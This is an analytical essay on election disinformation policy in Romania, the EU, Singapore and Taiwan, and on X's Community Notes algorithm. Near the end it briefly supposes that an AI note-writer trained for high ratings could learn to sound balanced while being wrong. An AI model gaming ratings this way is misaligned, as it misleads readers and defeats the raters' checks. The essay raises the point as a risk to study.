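The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked the Venice Commission, its advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may cancel an election. In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Commission declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case but said that annulment must be a last resort. The court needs clearly established facts that prove serious breaches of the law, and the breaches must be large enough that they may have changed the result. The court need not prove that they did change it, because that requirement would be too demanding.

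A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, bears the burden of proof. It has to explain what evidence it relied on and why it thinks the result could have been different. Candidates who stand to lose must have a chance to answer. The evidence cannot be only classified intelligence, because outsiders could not check it.

In 2016, Austrian judges annulled a presidential runoff because officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal votes, more than the winner's margin of about 31,000. The judges found no sign of cheating, but the breaches could have changed the result. In Romania, nobody could count the doubtful votes, because the alleged breach had affected people's opinions rather than the handling of their ballots.

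A rough calculation is still possible. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu in third place. To miss the runoff, he would have had to lose one in six of his 2.1 million votes, or about one in nine if the lost votes had gone equally to Lasconi and Ciolacu. If the polls were right that he started at 5%, he gained about 18 points, and the share of this rise that put him ahead of third place was:

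3.8 / 18 = 21%

So if hidden promotion produced more than about a fifth of his rise, it put him in the runoff. That is possible, but the polls may have missed many of his supporters from the start, and his own legal videos presumably won over many others. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require judges to find that the breaches more likely than not affected the result. Nobody has published an estimate of the effect of the illegal promotion alone, so it is hard to see how the Court could have known that this standard was met.

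The Venice Commission also finds it hard to see how a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, since even misleading political claims usually count as free expression, but it accepts that hidden financing can justify one if it was large enough. By this standard, the candidate's declared budget of zero was the Court's strongest ground. Its finding that voters had been misinformed was much weaker, as was any suggestion that success with an algorithm is unfair in itself.

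### The case for the annulment and the case against

Campaign rules exist so that candidates compete on roughly equal terms. If Georgescu's backers secretly spent €1 million while his rivals declared their spending and labelled their advertisements, the rivals were at a disadvantage because they had obeyed the law. A fine after the election would have been a small penalty for a candidate who had won the presidency. The Venice Commission similarly argues that such rules lose their effect if judges cannot remedy gross violations. Waiting was also risky, because as president Georgescu would have had influence over the people investigating him. Romania's president commands the armed forces and helps to choose the heads of the intelligence services and some of the constitutional judges.

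Politicians from several parties and human rights lawyers criticised the annulment. Lasconi, who had a good chance of winning the runoff, accused the Court of "trampling on democracy". APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission* argues that the Commission's report shows the annulment violated several democratic standards. The Commission did not say that, but the annulment met some of its criteria poorly. The notes were declassified and public by the time of the ruling, but much of the evidence behind them was still secret, and the candidates had only two days to respond to the notes.

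US Vice President JD Vance made the same case more bluntly in February 2025, when he told a conference in Munich that a democracy that could be destroyed by a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising was not very strong to begin with. His point about resilience is reasonable, but it does not answer the argument about equal rules, which would apply even if all the money had come from within Romania.

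The precedent worries me more than the thin evidence. Iohannis, whose term was due to end on December 21, declassified the notes that led to the annulment and then stayed in office because of it, until he resigned in February 2025. There is no evidence that he acted for this reason. But a less scrupulous president could use the same procedure to cancel an election that his side had lost, and some fake engagement will turn up in almost any campaign. EDMO (2025), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found clear signs of artificial amplification for three candidates in the rerun, including Dan, the eventual winner. Such signs do not show who bought the engagement, so a candidate's enemies could buy it for him to have his victory annulled.

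Since the Court extended Iohannis's term for months anyway, it probably would have done better to consider postponing the runoff by a few weeks, giving investigators time to get records from TikTok and the banks, and the candidates time to reply. The law did not clearly provide for either a postponement or what the Court did.

### The rerun

In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Most of Europe would not have barred Georgescu, who had no criminal conviction. When the Venice Commission surveyed its member states in 2009, it found that a conviction could make someone ineligible, but most states did not bar a candidate whose violations had caused an annulment.

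AUR's leader, George Simion, took Georgescu's place on the nationalist right. He won 41% in the first round on May 4, up from less than 37% for him and Georgescu combined in November. Anger at the annulment may explain some of this increase, but there were also fewer serious candidates. On May 18 Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion by 53.6% to 46.4%. Turnout was about 65%, up from 53% in the annulled round. Romanians had not given up on voting, though high turnout can reflect distrust of the system as well as trust in it.

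The result does not show that the annulment was right. Lasconi might have beaten Georgescu if the December 2024 runoff had gone ahead, and Romania would then have avoided the dispute.

### Blocking Russian media

A democracy can restrict propaganda without interfering with the vote, and Europe's largest attempt has been the EU's ban on two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik. EU governments imposed it in March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and have since extended it to many other outlets. The ban covers television, websites and social media accounts. RT's French branch sued, but the EU's General Court ruled against it that July. The court found the ban proportionate because it was temporary and applied to outlets that were under Kremlin control and were justifying a war.

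The outlets lost their television channels and their main accounts in Europe, but their websites have been harder to block. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, tested internet providers in several EU countries and found that the providers blocked fewer than a quarter of attempts to reach banned sites. Other websites, such as those in the Pravda network, also copy the outlets' material, and some chatbots still cite a banned outlet.

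In *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues tested whether the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik changed what people wrote. They measured the pro-Russian slant of some 776,000 tweets about the war in Ukraine and compared users in the EU with users in European countries outside it. Users who had interacted with RT or Sputnik became less pro-Russian after the ban, especially those who had been the most pro-Russian before it. The effect disappeared within two weeks. The researchers found signs that other suppliers of Russian propaganda had started posting more to fill the gap.

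Ukraine's ban on VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, did more to change people's habits. The site was among the most popular in Ukraine when President Petro Poroshenko ordered internet providers to block it in May 2017. Users could legally get round the block with a VPN, but Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, found that activity on the network fell sharply, and that users with strong ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as those with weak ones. This fits Roberts's finding in China that a little inconvenience puts most people off even when they can get round it.

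After the two bans, RT was easier to replace than VKontakte, because people who want the Kremlin's view of the war can get it from many other accounts. People value a social network because their friends are on it, so users had less reason to return to VKontakte once enough of their friends had left. Many Ukrainians moved to Facebook. Telegram, which VKontakte's Russian-born founder also created, later became a main source of news in Ukraine, and it also carries plenty of Russian propaganda.

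Neither study measured what people believed. Golovchenko counted activity, and tweets show only what people were willing to say in public. Some evidence suggests that cutting off a popular source could matter. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used differences in television reception to study Ukraine's 2014 elections and found that Russian television increased support for pro-Russian parties, mainly among people who already leaned that way. It had the opposite effect on some pro-Western viewers. But most people in the EU had never watched RT, so banning it could not have changed many minds.

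The ban also had a drawback, because Russia retaliated against European media and blocked 81 outlets at once in June 2024. Russians have far fewer independent sources than Europeans do, so each blocked outlet probably matters more to them than RT did to anyone in France.

### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the platforms instead. They must act on reports of illegal content, which other laws define. The DSA itself does not make false statements illegal. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess how their services might harm elections and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They have to undergo outside audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and let approved researchers study their data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual sales. Its 2024 election guidelines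 recommend that they have staff who know the country, label deepfakes and act against coordinated fake accounts.

On December 17, 2024, eleven days after the annulment, the Commission opened a case against TikTok. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommendations, and how it handled paid political content. TikTok had banned political advertising in 2019, but sponsors still paid influencers. The case was still open in January 2026, when the Romanian MEP Dan Barna complained that Europe needs rapid responses and not "post-factum findings". The Constitutional Court had annulled the election two days after the evidence became public, but the Commission had not reached a decision in over a year, despite having much stronger powers to get evidence from TikTok.

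Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them. Google and Meta stopped selling such advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Sponsors who obey the law have therefore lost a convenient way to reach voters, while those who secretly pay influencers can continue.

The House Republicans call the European rules censorship. In a report published in February 2026, they accused the Commission of pressing platforms to suppress political speech around several European elections since 2023, according to Spotmedia's *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report*. They also worry about speech in America, because a company that tightens its rules to satisfy Brussels may apply them everywhere. A Commission spokesperson called the claims "completely absurd and unfounded", European Interest's *In a harsh response to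 the US* reports. On the day of Romania's runoff, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, accused France of having asked him to silence conservative Romanian voices. France's foreign intelligence service denied it, according to DFRLab.

The critics have a point about the duty to reduce risks to elections, because it is vague and the fines are huge. Platforms therefore have much the same reason to delete too much as Chinese AI companies have to refuse too many requests. The Commission is also a political body, with its own preferences about who governs member states. The DSA would be easier to defend if an independent regulator enforced it, or if the duty covered only fake accounts and hidden payments.

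The objection is much weaker against disclosure, which doesn't require anyone to delete an opinion. The public knows about the 27,217 accounts because TikTok reported them, and researchers with access to its data could check the company's claims about who saw what. If TikTok had been able to show within a day who was paying the influencers, Romanians could have learned about the National Liberals' money before they voted, instead of almost four weeks afterwards.

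## Singapore and Taiwan: ordered corrections and open rebuttal

Romania cancelled a vote and the EU blocked Russian outlets, but a government can also leave a falsehood online and put a reply next to it. In Singapore, a minister can order people to publish the reply. Taiwan mostly relies on officials and volunteers, and nobody else has to carry their rebuttals. Both are wealthy Asian societies where most people are online, and both have held national elections since convincing deepfakes became cheap to make.

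### From a minister's finding to a court

Singapore passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, known as POFMA, in 2019. Any minister can use it after finding that someone has communicated a false statement of fact online in Singapore and that acting is in the public interest. Both conditions are broad. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) treats a statement as false if any part of it is misleading, and as communicated if a single user in Singapore can see it. The public interest covers health, security and elections, as well as preventing a loss of public confidence in the government.

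The minister then instructs the POFMA Office, part of the state's media regulator, to issue an order. This is usually a correction direction, which requires the author to add a notice that the statement is false but lets the original stay up. If the author does not comply within about a day, the minister typically orders the platform to show the notice instead.

A recipient who disagrees must first ask the minister to cancel the order. According to the POFMA Office's *Application Form*, the minister should reply within two working days, and silence counts as a refusal. The recipient then has 14 days to appeal to the High Court. Singapore Courts' *Appeals under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* lists a filing fee of S$200 and no hearing fees for the first three days, and the court normally hears the case within a couple of weeks. The correction stays up in the meantime,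 though a judge can suspend the order if complying looks technically impossible, according to the text of the Act on the legal website LawPlayer.

Judges can review only part of the minister's decision. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on challenges by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party and a news site, The Online Citizen. It upheld the law and set out five questions for reviewing an order. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains them: what the minister took the statement to mean, whether the post says that, whether it is a claim of fact, whether it is false, and whether anyone in Singapore could read it. The recipient must raise a reasonable suspicion that the order fails on one of these points before the minister has to prove anything. The minister alone decides whether the public interest calls for an order.

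The first two questions give ministers considerable discretion. The party had written of a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals losing their jobs. The minister took this to mean that the number was rising, which was false. The judges upheld the order because an appreciable share of readers would have understood it that way, and one reasonable but false reading is enough. An author may therefore have to defend a claim they did not explicitly make. The party won on one point, about a chart, because the minister had counted permanent residents as "local" and readers would not have. The Online Citizen lost, although it had only reported a Malaysian group's allegations about hangings in a Singapore prison. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that neutrally reports an accusation of bribery could also receive an order if it cannot support the accusation.

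By 2024 the courts had fully dismissed six challenges and partly allowed only this one, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*. The government then issued a new correction to replace the part it had lost.

### Who gets the orders

The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases since the law took effect. One case can involve several orders.

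| Measure | What it requires | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction direction | The author adds a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform shows the notice to users who saw the falsehood | 39 |
| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers or broadcasters show a notice to everyone | 5 |
| Stop communication or disabling direction | The author removes the falsehood, or a platform blocks it | 0 |
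| Access blocking or disabling order | Internet providers or platforms block a whole site or page | 8 |
| Declared online location | A site that repeats falsehoods warns its visitors and stops earning money | 25 |

The zeros support the government's claim that it prefers correction to removal. But a small news site might fear the last measure more than a deletion, because losing its income could force it to close. The law also creates criminal offences, and the POFMA Office's *Media Centre* lists a March 2026 announcement that prosecutors would charge a man under it.

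Three recipients account for 60 of the 163 orders reviewed in the Straits Times article *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024). Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review, received 27, The Online Citizen and its successor 21, and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam 12. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, had already counted 83 uses of the law in two years in *Dictating the Internet* (2021), and objected that most were directed at people such as politicians outside the government. Three of the first four cases concerned opposition politicians or parties, which the government called a coincidence (South China Morning Post, *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it’s a ‘coincidence’ that politicians targeted*).

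Critics of a government make more claims about it than its supporters do, so the list of who received orders cannot prove bias. A fair test would compare how ministers treat equally false statements from critics and supporters. Outsiders can't run that test, because they see the orders but not the complaints that led to no order. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament in February 2025 that the public had reported 1,276 possible falsehoods since 2021 (MDDI (2025)). Only 37 of those reports concerned statements that later drew an order. The rest may have been jokes, opinions or trivial mistakes, but the ministry also makes that judgment.

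### The government's case, and claims about ministers

The main argument for POFMA is speed. In April 2020 a Facebook page accused the government of hiding Covid-19 cases, and the authorities ordered a correction the same day. In the Straits Times review, the most common delay was one day, but the average was 6.25 days because some orders took weeks. A delay of 6.25 days would take up more than two-thirds of a nine-day election campaign.

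The second argument is that readers can see both versions. Eugene Tan, a law professor, compares the correction to a right of reply, and the Court of Appeal held that it does not restrict speech, because the author may keep making the same statement. This is close to Brandeis's remedy of more speech, but Brandeis expected critics to answer a statement in their own name, whereas POFMA makes the speaker publish the government's answer under threat of prosecution.

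The arrangement looks worst when the disputed claim is about ministers. In 2023 Singaporeans asked how two of them came to rent large state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road. One was K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, who had proposed the correction law and issued more orders under it than anyone else. The anti-corruption bureau found no wrongdoing. Ministers issued 11 orders over the affair, including one to the magazine Jom, partly for its account of how a senior minister had answered questions about conflicts of interest, according to MDDI's *Issuance of Correction Directions under POFMA to Jom* (2023).

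In 2024 Jeyaretnam wrote that the prime minister and the law minister could influence the bonuses of particular High Court judges. MinLaw's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the POFMA to Kenneth Jeyaretnam* replied that the chief justice sets the bonuses, within limits fixed by law. The ministry is probably right about the rules. But ministers should not be the first to rule on a claim that they influence judges, and a similar claim would have been true in Peru.

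Giving the first decision to a judge or an independent body would meet much of this objection, but corrections would be somewhat slower. Singapore does something a little like this during elections, when senior civil servants take over the ministers' powers. They issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 campaign. Civil servants still answer to ministers after the election, so the safeguard is fairly weak.

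Nobody has published a good measurement of how the corrections affect beliefs. In *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* (Teo 2025), the digital minister concedes that people may still believe a falsehood after it is corrected, and that a correction does not reach everyone who saw the original. After the 2020 election, 39% of about 2,000 people surveyed were confident that rules such as POFMA had reduced false information online. The law also requires someone to receive the order, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told the Straits Times that little could be done about anonymous messages that blamed particular ethnic groups for spreading Covid-19.

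### A law against fake candidates

In October 2024, Singapore passed a law against deepfakes of election candidates. From the formal start of an election until the polls close, it bans online election advertising that someone has digitally made or altered and that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. Labelling the material is no defence because, as the minister explained in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (Teo, 2024), viewers may miss a label and others can cut it off. The law exempts private messages, obvious satire and reports by authorised news outlets. Election officials can order people and platforms to take the material down, and a platform that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

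The law also tries to deal with the liar's dividend. A candidate who wants a video removed must declare that it is false, and officials then run their own technical checks. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) adds that a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined or lose the seat. A politician would therefore take a serious risk by calling a genuine recording fake, at least in an official complaint. Few of the American deepfake laws create such a risk.

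Singapore voted on May 3, 2025, and nobody used either law during the election, according to *Countering misinformation requires both laws and access to trusted news sources* (Goh, 2025). The broadcaster CNA found 73 AI-made or altered videos about the election on TikTok within five days in April. Many were silly, showing politicians in football kit or imperial robes, but 11 contained manipulated images of likely candidates and might have broken the new law, according to Connected to India's *Surge in AI videos on Singapore GE2025 raises concerns*. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) reports that about a third of 2,071 voters surveyed had come across AI-manipulated content at least sometimes.

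The threat of removal may have deterred forgers, or hardly anyone may have wanted to make forgeries of candidates in an election that the governing party was almost certain to win. The law went unused in a quiet campaign, so this one election is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The authorities did order removals under other election rules. They told Meta to block posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean who had become an Australian citizen, because foreigners may not campaign in Singapore (MHA (2025)). All three were real people giving opinions under their own names or a known alias. The digital ministry made no removal requests for suspected fake accounts but helped Meta investigate them (MDDI (2025)), and Meta then acted under its own rules.

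Outside elections, deepfakes of politicians fall under POFMA and a law on online crime. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked how the government decides when a video of a minister is too obviously fake to need correcting. The ministry answered that no single factor is decisive (MDDI (2026)), which leaves the decision to ministers' judgment.

### How Taiwan answers rumours

Taiwan's government tried to rebut rumours quickly and with humour, so that people would pass the rebuttals on. Ministries aimed to answer within hours, with a headline of at most 20 characters, 200 characters of text and two pictures. Audrey Tang, the programmer who was digital minister until 2024, called the approach "humour over rumour". In February 2020 people began hoarding toilet paper because of a rumour that mask factories were using up the raw material. Premier Su Tseng-chang posted a cartoon of himself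 from behind, with a caption reminding people that everyone has only one bottom, and a table showing that masks and toilet paper are made from different materials. The panic soon passed, though it might have passed anyway once shops restocked. During China's salt panic of 2011, censors responded by deleting posts.

Many rumours in Taiwan travel through private chats on the messaging app LINE, where officials cannot see them. Users who doubt a message can forward it to the chatbot run by Cofacts, a volunteer project founded in 2016. The chatbot searches a public database for earlier replies. If it finds none, the message joins a queue, and any volunteer can write an answer with sources. Other users rate the answers, and the chatbot sends them to the next person who asks. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman compared Cofacts with professional Taiwanese fact-checkers in 2023 and found that it was generally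 faster and about as accurate, but depended heavily on a few very active volunteers. Cofacts also helps only people who already doubt a message enough to ask about it.

Polis, an American open-source tool, deals with disagreement about policy rather than false claims. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they cannot reply, so they gain nothing by starting a fight. The software groups people who vote alike and displays the statements that every group supports. In 2015 the civic project vTaiwan used it for a dispute about the taxi app Uber. Supporters and opponents formed separate groups, but both backed statements about insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers, and the government wrote several of these into its new rules.

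Polis participants choose themselves, much like the people who email a regulator, and the government can ignore the result. vTaiwan's influence faded after its early successes. In March 2024 Tang's ministry tried to fix the self-selection problem when it sought advice on deepfake advertisements, which scammers were making with the faces of well-known people. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and, from those who volunteered, picked about 450 people who reflected the population. They discussed the problem in small online groups and largely favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses. Parliament passed a law along those lines that July. The law restricted information, but a cross-section of citizens had proposed the restriction, and it depended on who was paying rather than on what they said about politics.

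### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, AI-made presenters on video sites read passages from an anonymous e-book full of sexual and political slurs against the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. In a fake recording on election day, the businessman Terry Gou, who had left the race, endorsed a rival of the governing party's candidate, Lai Ching-te. In *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024), Microsoft attributed the recording to a group linked to the Chinese state and said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it.

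Other videos claimed that officials were miscounting votes. Fact-checkers could rebut these within hours because Taiwanese officials hold up each paper ballot and read it aloud, and anyone may watch and film. Lai, whom Beijing openly opposed, won with 40% of the vote, but his Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) lost its majority in parliament. These results do not suggest that a Chinese operation succeeded, but voters also cared about wages and housing, so the results cannot show how much the rebuttals helped.

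Pressure was greater before the local elections of November 28, 2026. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of the year, about 48% more than before. The count comes from an intelligence agency, includes items that are only disputed, and will rise if the agency searches more thoroughly. Officials also sent Meta a list of nearly 2,700 suspect accounts on its Threads app, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).

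Journalists found more specific evidence. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter traced more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). The videos had tens of millions of views, over half of them in the last four months. The most widely shared put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei and a long-standing critic of Beijing, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and went to court. Some accounts that spread the videos had ties to a Chinese company, some wrote in the simplified characters that Taiwan does not use, and they mostly posted during office hours. Tsai's university had clearly and authoritatively refuted the claim that she faked her London doctorate in 2019, but one of the videos revived it seven years later.

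Vanderbilt University researchers also described AI-generated personas that promoted pro-Beijing views, according to a New York Times report summarised in Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). These personas may be closer to a malicious swarm than anything investigators found in Moldova.

None of these counts measures votes. Experts interviewed by Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, thought that such campaigns could wear down trust in democracy even if they changed no votes. Suspicion alone can wear down some of that trust. In October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people supporting Shen online were paid propagandists. It is easy to accuse real opponents of this in a country that does face thousands of fake accounts.

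### Where Taiwan restricts

Taiwan also uses criminal law against foreign influence, so it is less open than admirers of its cartoons sometimes suggest. Parliament passed the Anti-Infiltration Act less than two weeks before the January 2020 election. The act allows prison terms of up to five years for people who campaign, lobby or donate on the instructions or with the money of a hostile foreign force. Because it targets hidden sponsorship, it is easier to defend than a ban on false statements. It would have covered most of what Shor's network did in Moldova. Opponents feared that its vague terms could catch ordinary contact with China. Courts have provided some protection by acquitting a number of people accused of arranging cheap trips to China for voters.

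The decision about CTi News is harder to reconcile with openness. In November 2020 the broadcasting regulator refused to renew the China-friendly channel's licence, citing repeated violations and interference in the news by its main shareholder, a businessman with large interests in China. The regulator's concern was reasonable, since the Montesinos case showed how an owner's private interests can distort a news programme. But the channel was one of the government's harshest critics, and the government had nominated the regulator's members. CTi continued on YouTube, so viewers could still watch it. In 2023 a Taipei court ordered the regulator to reconsider, and the regulator appealed.

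Taiwan also had a law against deepfakes of candidates more than a year before Singapore. Under a 2023 amendment, a candidate can ask the police to examine a suspect recording, and if they find it fake, platforms have two days to remove it. In December 2025 the interior ministry ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with about three million Taiwanese users, citing fraud. The two countries therefore differ more in who uses their powers, how often, and how freely other people can object than in which powers they hold.

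### Notes that opponents agree on

People who distrust the government will distrust its rebuttals. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, tries to avoid this problem by letting users of the social network X write corrections and other users decide which ones appear. Because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp correct the smaller one, X uses a bridging algorithm, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree. Polis looks for similar agreement among its groups.

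Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then looks for the values that best explain all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The software infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels marking anyone as left-wing or right-wing. The last term is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways, so it accounts for approval that comes from taking sides. The remaining value is the note's helpfulness, and X generally shows the note if it reaches about 0.4.

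Suppose the overall average is 0.3. Ann has a viewpoint of +1, Ben has a viewpoint of −1, and neither is unusually lenient.

| Note | Ann's rating | Ben's rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Typical lies from this party" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| A link to the official figures, with a dig at the author | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Yes |
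| A link to the official figures | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |

For the first note, the formula gives Ann 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1, and Ben 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0, which matches their ratings. If 90 people like Ann and 10 like Ben rate the note in the same way, its average rating is 0.9. But the same values still explain every rating, so its helpfulness remains 0.2 and X does not show it. More votes from people like Ann cannot change that, so the note needs approval from people like Ben. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings and applies further checks.

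Published notes seem to be mostly accurate, although agreement across camps doesn't guarantee truth. Researchers writing in the medical journal JAMA in 2024 checked 205 published notes about Covid-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But many good notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which contributors had written accurate notes. X was not showing the note to users on 209 of them, or 74%. Falsehoods that one party badly wants to believe are the hardest to correct this way, and they may be the ones that matter most in an election.

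### Too late for most readers

Notes do reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%. Over the whole life of a post, however, the reduction was only about 12%. These two figures imply how late the notes were:

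0.12 / 0.46 = 26%

Only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note. Chuai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear drop in engagement with misleading posts after X expanded the programme, and they also attributed this to the delay. Reposts measure spread rather than belief, and a person who shared a post in its first hour may never see the note, although X notifies users who interacted with a post before it received one.

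AI can shorten the part of the delay spent writing notes. In July 2025 X began letting outside developers run AI programs that write notes, and in February 2026 it added notes that an AI drafts and people then improve. Humans still rate the notes, and an AI-written note has to pass the same test as any other. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested their own AI writer on the live system with more than 1,600 notes. Raters across the political spectrum rated its notes higher than human-written notes on the same posts.

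That is encouraging, but raters judge whether a note seems helpful, and in the persuasion experiments people were poor at noticing an AI's false claims. A program trained to get high ratings could learn to sound balanced and well sourced even when it is wrong. Too many AI notes could also exhaust the volunteers who rate them, so that the delay would come from rating notes instead of writing them. Li and other researchers had warned of both problems in a 2025 paper written with members of X's team.

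A hostile government could also manipulate the ratings. The algorithm resists a crowd of fake accounts that all lean one way, but a patient operator could give half its accounts a left-wing rating history and the other half a right-wing one. If they all then approved the same false note, it would look like agreement between opponents. A malicious swarm could run such accounts cheaply, so X would need reliable ways to verify that raters are real people. Outsiders can at least look for such patterns, because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, whereas they have no similar way to check the Singapore government's reasons for leaving a falsehood uncorrected.

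### Why neither country can settle the argument

Singapore and Taiwan differ in too many other ways to be treated as an experiment. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959 and won 87 of 97 seats in 2025 with 65.6% of the vote, according to the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Taiwan's presidency has changed parties three times since 2000. A Taiwanese minister who abused a power like POFMA's could expect rivals to hold it within a few years, which is a strong reason for restraint that a Singaporean minister does not have.

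Reporters Without Borders put Singapore 126th of 180 countries for press freedom, according to Lingua Sinica's *Unsuspecting Singapore*, while Taiwan ranks in the top 30. Yet 75% of Singaporeans in a Reuters Institute survey trusted the Straits Times, far above the level of trust in news in Taiwan. Teo treats the Singaporean figure as an achievement, and it may be one, since accurate reporting should earn trust. But people can also trust a newspaper because they rarely hear it contradicted, and we can't tell from trust ratings alone which explanation is right.

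The third large difference is foreign pressure. China claims Taiwan as its territory and wants to change how its people vote. The experts surveyed by V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, have for years rated Taiwan among the countries most exposed to false information from foreign governments. The foreign interference that Singapore announced during its 2025 election campaign consisted of a handful of Facebook posts. If deepfakes did less harm in Singapore, it could be mainly because fewer people were making them. If Taiwan's democracy has held up under much greater pressure, its voters' long familiarity with Beijing's methods may have helped as much as the cartoons and chatbots did.

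Experiments within each country would be more informative. Singapore could have platforms show users the same correction, attributed at random to a minister, a judge or an independent fact-checker, and ask them a week later what they believed. If the minister's version worked as well among opposition voters as the others did, one of the main practical objections to POFMA would be much weaker. Taiwan could delay a random selection of its official rebuttals of harmless rumours by a few hours to measure how much speed matters. Neither test would show whether ministers pick their targets fairly. Someone outside the government would have to see the complaints that ministers chose not to act on to judge that.
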